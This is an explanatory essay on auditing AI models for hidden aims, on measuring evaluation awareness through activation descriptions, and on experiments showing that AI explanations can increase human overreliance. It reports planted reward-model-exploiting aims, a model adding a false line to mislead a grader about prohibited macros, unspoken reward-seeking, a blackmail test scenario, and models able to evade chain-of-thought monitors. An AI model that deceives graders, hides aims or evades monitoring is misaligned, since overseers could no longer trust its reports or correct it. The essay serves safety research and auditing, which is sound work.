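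Interventions showed that these features affected the model's answers. After listing some top law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of runs and to vote in 56%. According to the invented study, reward models score both highly. When the researchers suppressed the features for the errors, the rates fell to 6% and zero.

The features mattered less when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the push towards "chocolate" came through other routes, apparently because training had made recommending it a habit. Even so, strongly suppressing the features changed the answer to "vegetables". A single odd behaviour can therefore come partly from an aim and partly from a habit, and it might persist if an auditor removed only the aim.

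An auditor of a real model might not get this far. The researchers had trained their transcoder on text that included the invented documents, so it had many examples to learn a feature for the study from.

### Rerunning the game with automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

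Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic says that in these earlier experiments the tools worked by leading the auditor to the training data that explained the aim. That is less useful for a real model, which may have picked up an aim that no training document describes.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tools in a new version of the game. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original study. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the model's odd habits; it had to establish that the model knew these habits matched known errors in reward models.

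Without access to the training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time when they could read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, and less than 3% of the time when they couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected this habit with the others.

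Auditors did better with only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents, than with all the training data. Auditors with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from the later training and looked there, while those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once. The descriptions improved the results of auditors with all the data, but not those of auditors with only the first-stage data.

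The rerun shows that an auditor can sometimes find an aim without finding its source, although the auditor failed more than five times out of six. Some of the conditions also favoured the new method. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found the feature for reward-model errors. When they trained an autoencoder on a layer two thirds of the way through, its descriptions covered individual habits but not the aim behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

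The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the Oxford documents. It may have drawn on that knowledge to name the study instead of reading it in the activation. This hardly matters for finding the aim, because the knowledge came from the audited model's own training. But it weakens the claim that the aim was present in the particular activation described.

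### How much a clean audit is worth

In the largest comparison of tools, reading the model's internals did not perform best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of Haiku's ten final guesses was right.

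With ordinary conversation alone, Haiku won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence, but Haiku failed to use it, could not separate it from noise, or did not turn it into the right hypothesis. The study did not test natural language autoencoders, which were developed later.

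Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than those that had learned it only from examples. With the best tool, Haiku won more than 80% of the time on the first kind. Marks's model had also learned from documents describing its aim, so the auditing game may have been easier than a search for an aim that arose in ordinary training.

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release procedure in a similar way. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result is only weak evidence that the procedure would catch a model that conceals its aim. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its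 own auditing game to evaluate ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform (*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, 2025).

Marks told VentureBeat that if auditors who are known to be good at finding hidden goals fail to find one, that provides some assurance. How much depends on how often they find such goals when they exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 42% of hidden aims, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 6%, compared with about 1% if they find 90%. These detection rates have to be measured on planted aims, and nobody knows whether real ones are as easy to find.

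### Does the model recognize a test?

An audit can also mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The researchers then see whether Claude blackmails him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

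A single description is weak evidence, because the verbalizer produces many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions referred to a test. For each conversation, they picked 50 random positions in Claude's responses and used a judge model to check the description of each. If at least one description referred to a test, they counted the conversation as showing evaluation awareness. The judge's verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

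By this measure, evaluation awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they checked. On 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its text. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

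The researchers chose a 5% threshold because the judge had flagged 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, and they took this 4% rate as a rough level of noise. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a result slightly above 5% means little, but the 26% result is much harder to attribute to noise.

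Nobody can observe directly whether Claude recognizes a test. The researchers instead changed three things that should make recognition more or less likely, and checked whether the measure followed:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. The measure was generally higher on the evaluations, as the figures above show.
2. They changed Claude's activations. They recorded the difference between its activations after a prompt saying that it was being tested and after a matched prompt that didn't say so. Adding this difference during six evaluations raised the measure on all six, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six.
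3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but deny that this makes it a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. This is a serious objection to the first and third comparisons. One of the descriptions counted as aware was only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench, and recognizing a format doesn't require a belief about being tested.

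The second comparison only partly answers the objection. The prompts stayed the same, so their format can't explain the change. But the researchers had inserted a pattern derived from a statement about testing, so the result mainly shows that the verbalizer can report such a pattern when it is there. It doesn't show that the pattern was present when Claude worked on the unaltered evaluations.

The measure is also not *calibrated*, meaning that a rate of 26% doesn't tell us that Claude recognized 26% of the tests. The number depends on how many positions the researchers read. Suppose each description independently has a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test. Then the chance of at least one mention in 50 descriptions is

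1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

The figure would be about 6% with 10 descriptions per conversation and about 70% with 200, although nothing about Claude would have changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The measure can also underestimate how often the model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the measure detected awareness. The responses were thousands of words long, so a sample of 50 random positions easily missed the passage where Claude wrote this. More worryingly, the descriptions of positions right next to such passages didn't mention a test either. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

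Even a perfect measure of a model's awareness of being tested would not show whether that awareness affects its behaviour. One way to find out is to make the tests more realistic and see whether the model acts differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real codebases, tool definitions and instructions from actual use. Its average realism score, which measures how hard its conversations are to tell from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audited models' rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring for that kind of cheating, although the audits were still often recognizable.

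### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

A model can also take a grader into account without treating the situation as a safety test. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions did, and they presented the false line as a trick to mislead the grader.

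Reading the program's code is enough to prove that the line was false. The descriptions add a claim about motive, which is the hardest kind to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no intervention on this example, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the model was trying to trick a grader.

The researchers did intervene in a simpler case with Claude Opus 4.6. The instructions contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was included, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions included statements that even numbers earned a reward, that this might be a test of alignment, and that both kinds of answer were still under consideration.

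As in the rhyme experiment, the researchers edited the descriptions, changing "reward" to "penalty", and then changed the activation to match at a single position, the end of the formula. Claude still always answered with a number, but it gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is evidence that a representation of the reward influenced the choice, but not that the representation was a belief.

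The behaviour was fragile and depended on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even tiny numerical differences in how the model ran. The researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude, so outsiders can't easily check it. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but not how often this happens in normal use.

### System cards and release decisions

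Developers publish much of their pre-release testing in *system cards*, long reports that accompany new models. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes its use of activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders in the alignment assessment as experimental. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of which did not appear in its text. The model's internals also indicated that it registered some reckless actions as violations while carrying them out. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed much more evaluation awareness in its written text than earlier models did.

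OpenAI's published checks appear to rely more on text and behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade or reward it. This excludes any reasoning the model doesn't write out. The release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned and cites a test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

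That is a large improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't show why the behaviour improved, since a model that recognized the test could also score zero. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

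Reading the chain of thought is also becoming a less dependable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that models of this class could evade the company's monitors, based mostly on tests that instructed them to do so. The risk seemed largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's finding that models must write out hard steps but can omit simple influences. In September 2026, Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning text is the main clue. Training that rewards or penalizes the content of the reasoning text can make it less informative, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of avoiding such training.

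Outsiders can question a developer's conclusions but can't repeat measurements that need the model's activations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) argues that Anthropic's card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argues that the card's evaluators may agree because they share assumptions, since most of them are Claude models too. The same concern applies to the measurements on Opus 4.6, because the verbalizer was a copy of that model.

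The most useful result for an actual release concerned a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, as though the user's "real" language were Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. For a suspected hidden aim, the training data may contain no comparable evidence.

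Anthropic has also moved some checks earlier. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the company set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before making the model available in its internal agent tools. The team included interpretability researchers. Early testing matters because a model with a hidden aim could do damage inside the company before public release.

It is less clear how much the internal readouts influence the final judgement. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything found in the models' activations. METR tested the models externally and supported Anthropic's assessment of how much they speed up AI research, which is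 a separate question from whether they have a hidden aim.

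## Experiments on people who read explanations

An auditor can rerun a model or inspect its activations, but most people who receive an explanation only read it and decide whether to accept the model's answer. Ideally, the explanation would help them notice when the answer is wrong. To test whether it does, researchers give people problems with known solutions and advice from a model that is sometimes mistaken.

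### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from *overreliance* (accepting wrong answers) and *underreliance* (rejecting right ones).

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a model's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

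| What the officer sees or does | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Recommendation and a persuasive explanation | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Recommendation and an explanation she can check | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Accepts everything unread | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the reader's overreliance from 50% to 90%. Her accuracy still improves because most of the recommendations she now accepts are right, but she would do even better if she accepted every recommendation unread.

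When an experiment reports only accuracy, persuasion can look like understanding. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that most earlier studies found explanations helpful, but usually with models much more accurate than the people they advised. Its experiments used tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that on these tasks, explanations brought no improvement over the model's answer alone, and made people more likely to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong.

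### Visual puzzles and law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which science and engineering students were paid for each right answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of patterns. They answered alone, then saw a model's answer and then an explanation, and could change their choice after each. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a small network trained on such puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

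In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups solved ten puzzles each. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw a model's answer, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heat map, or the model's probability for each option. Cohen and colleagues measured *error recovery*, the share of the model's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Error recovery was 16.2% with text explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Students accepted 84.2% of the model's right answers with text explanations and 75.8% with probabilities.

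In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called this a "Persuasion Paradox" and concluded that fluent explanations substantially suppress error recovery. The revised version reports no significant difference in error recovery (p = .055) or accuracy across the four kinds of help, and concludes only that the best kind depends on the task.

The milder conclusion fits the data better. With 20 students per group and four wrong answers each, the two percentages are 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. The text group also saw Claude's mistakes, while the probability group saw the small network's, on puzzles the researchers selected separately. If Claude's mistakes were harder to spot, recovery would have been lower regardless of the explanations. But a study with groups this small could easily miss a real effect, so the result doesn't show that the explanations were harmless.

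The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 advised 80 students in four groups, again with six right answers and four wrong ones:

| Shown with ChatGPT's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
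| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations improved both accuracy and recovery. The students who read them were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%, although they still missed more than half of its errors. The evidence for higher accuracy is strong, but the evidence for better recovery is less certain because the paper prints exactly the same test statistics for both, which suggests a copying mistake.

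### The average benefit is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles with 7,706 participants. People who saw an explanation did slightly better than those who saw only the model's answer. The difference was 0.09 times the typical spread between participants, which would put the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of those without one. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The difference was 0.11 for feature attributions, but no type of explanation was significantly better than another.

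An average like this can hide large effects in opposite directions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. An image network gave each person ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones. Compared with judging alone, accuracy changed as follows:

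| Shown to the participant | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Plus a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Plus a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation therefore added 4.8 points when the network was right and cost 6.5 more points when it was wrong. If p is the share of right diagnoses, its net effect is

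4.8 × p − 6.5 × (1 − p)

The network got ten of the twelve diagnoses right, so the explanation produced a net gain of about 2.9 points, even though readers caught fewer of the errors. If readers reacted the same way to a less accurate network, the explanation would do more harm than good once the network was right less than about 58% of the time.

GPT-4V, a separate model from the image network, wrote these explanations to justify each of the network's diagnoses, and nothing ensured that they were faithful to the network's computation. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, colour and border as though they met the criteria for melanoma. Untrained readers could not easily tell that these features did not meet the criteria.

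In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, but worsened their decisions when it was wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment with people screening entries to a competition for social projects. Recommendations alone improved their decisions, while recommendations with written explanations only made them comply more often.

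### When checking is cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation helps only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer, and for most tasks no explanation makes that easy.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort in five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path did not reduce overreliance on small and medium mazes, but it did on the largest, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, because following the highlighted path is much easier than solving a maze that size.

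The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance. People therefore seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

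This might explain why Cohen and colleagues got different results on their two tasks. Students can check a claim about an argument against the argument itself, but they have to translate a verbal description of a pattern back into shapes, as with the written maze directions. The prompt for the law questions also asked ChatGPT to comment on every option, which may have helped students find a better one. But the tasks differed in both model and material, so Cohen and colleagues can't isolate the cause. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the source of their expert explanations, had found no benefit from them, so an explanation doesn't always make law questions easy to check.

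An explanation can make an answer easy to check without being faithful to the model's reasoning. An unbroken path through a maze proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. A refused applicant can check that her debts are as high as the bank's letter states, but not whether the model refused her because of them. These experiments measure how well people catch wrong answers, but an auditor also needs to catch explanations that misstate how the model reached a right answer.

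People may also learn when to distrust a model if they find out afterwards whether it was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did clearly worse (−0.31, on the same kind of scale as Haag's). When they got both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (0.3), but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Feedback is also often incomplete in practice. For example, a bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

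### Doctors, developers and auditors

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. The physicians benefited from the AI's help, and wrong explanations did not mislead them as they had misled the public. According to Digital Health Insights, their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form their initial opinion.

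Part of the contrast may come from the tasks. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The public, choosing between two options, started at 69.7%. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with a written explanation.

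Other evidence also suggests that experience reduces overreliance without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

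In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Explanations seemed to help these specialists. Those who read step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The results give little support for the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% without it.

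Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but there was no significant effect on cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning may mainly have persuaded radiologists to accept right answers. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses was riskier, because when the first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63% of the time.

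Few of these experiments involved developers or auditors, and Haag's analysis leaves out explanations meant for diagnosing faults in models. The percentages from lay readers shouldn't apply directly to people who can spend days on one model and rerun it to test a suspicion. They may be able to check an explanation easily, even if it proves nothing by itself.

The effects of effort and timing probably carry over to auditors. An auditor who can't test a description of a model's motive is in much the same position as a lay reader with a photograph of a mole, and she would benefit from writing down her own hypothesis before reading the description. Technical users can also fail to act on what an explanation shows. In the planted-bug study, some testers recommended a dog-breed classifier even though its heat maps highlighted the background. Auditors seldom get feedback, except when they practise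 on models with planted aims.

### What readers' approval measures

Researchers often ask people how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation is because this is much easier than measuring which errors they catch, but the answers can be misleading. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), the explanations increased people's sense of understanding, their trust and how useful they found the explanations, and these increases partly accounted for greater overreliance. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found all the formats about equally helpful but performed differently depending on the format. In Xu and colleagues' study, when the image network was right, lay participants followed written explanations more than heat maps, and the gap was larger when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

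Approval and performance can also agree. In both of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons between groups, the kind of help that students rated highest also went with the highest accuracy. But the students couldn't see what the model had computed, so their approval still measured plausibility.

A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful to people. Automated observers can show that an explanation contains information about a model's other answers, but a person may not be able to extract it. For example, the written maze directions described the same kind of path as the highlighted line but did not reduce overreliance. Similarly, if a bank gave its loan officer an exact list of how 200 internal features contributed to a refusal, she might never notice that the postcode had decided it.
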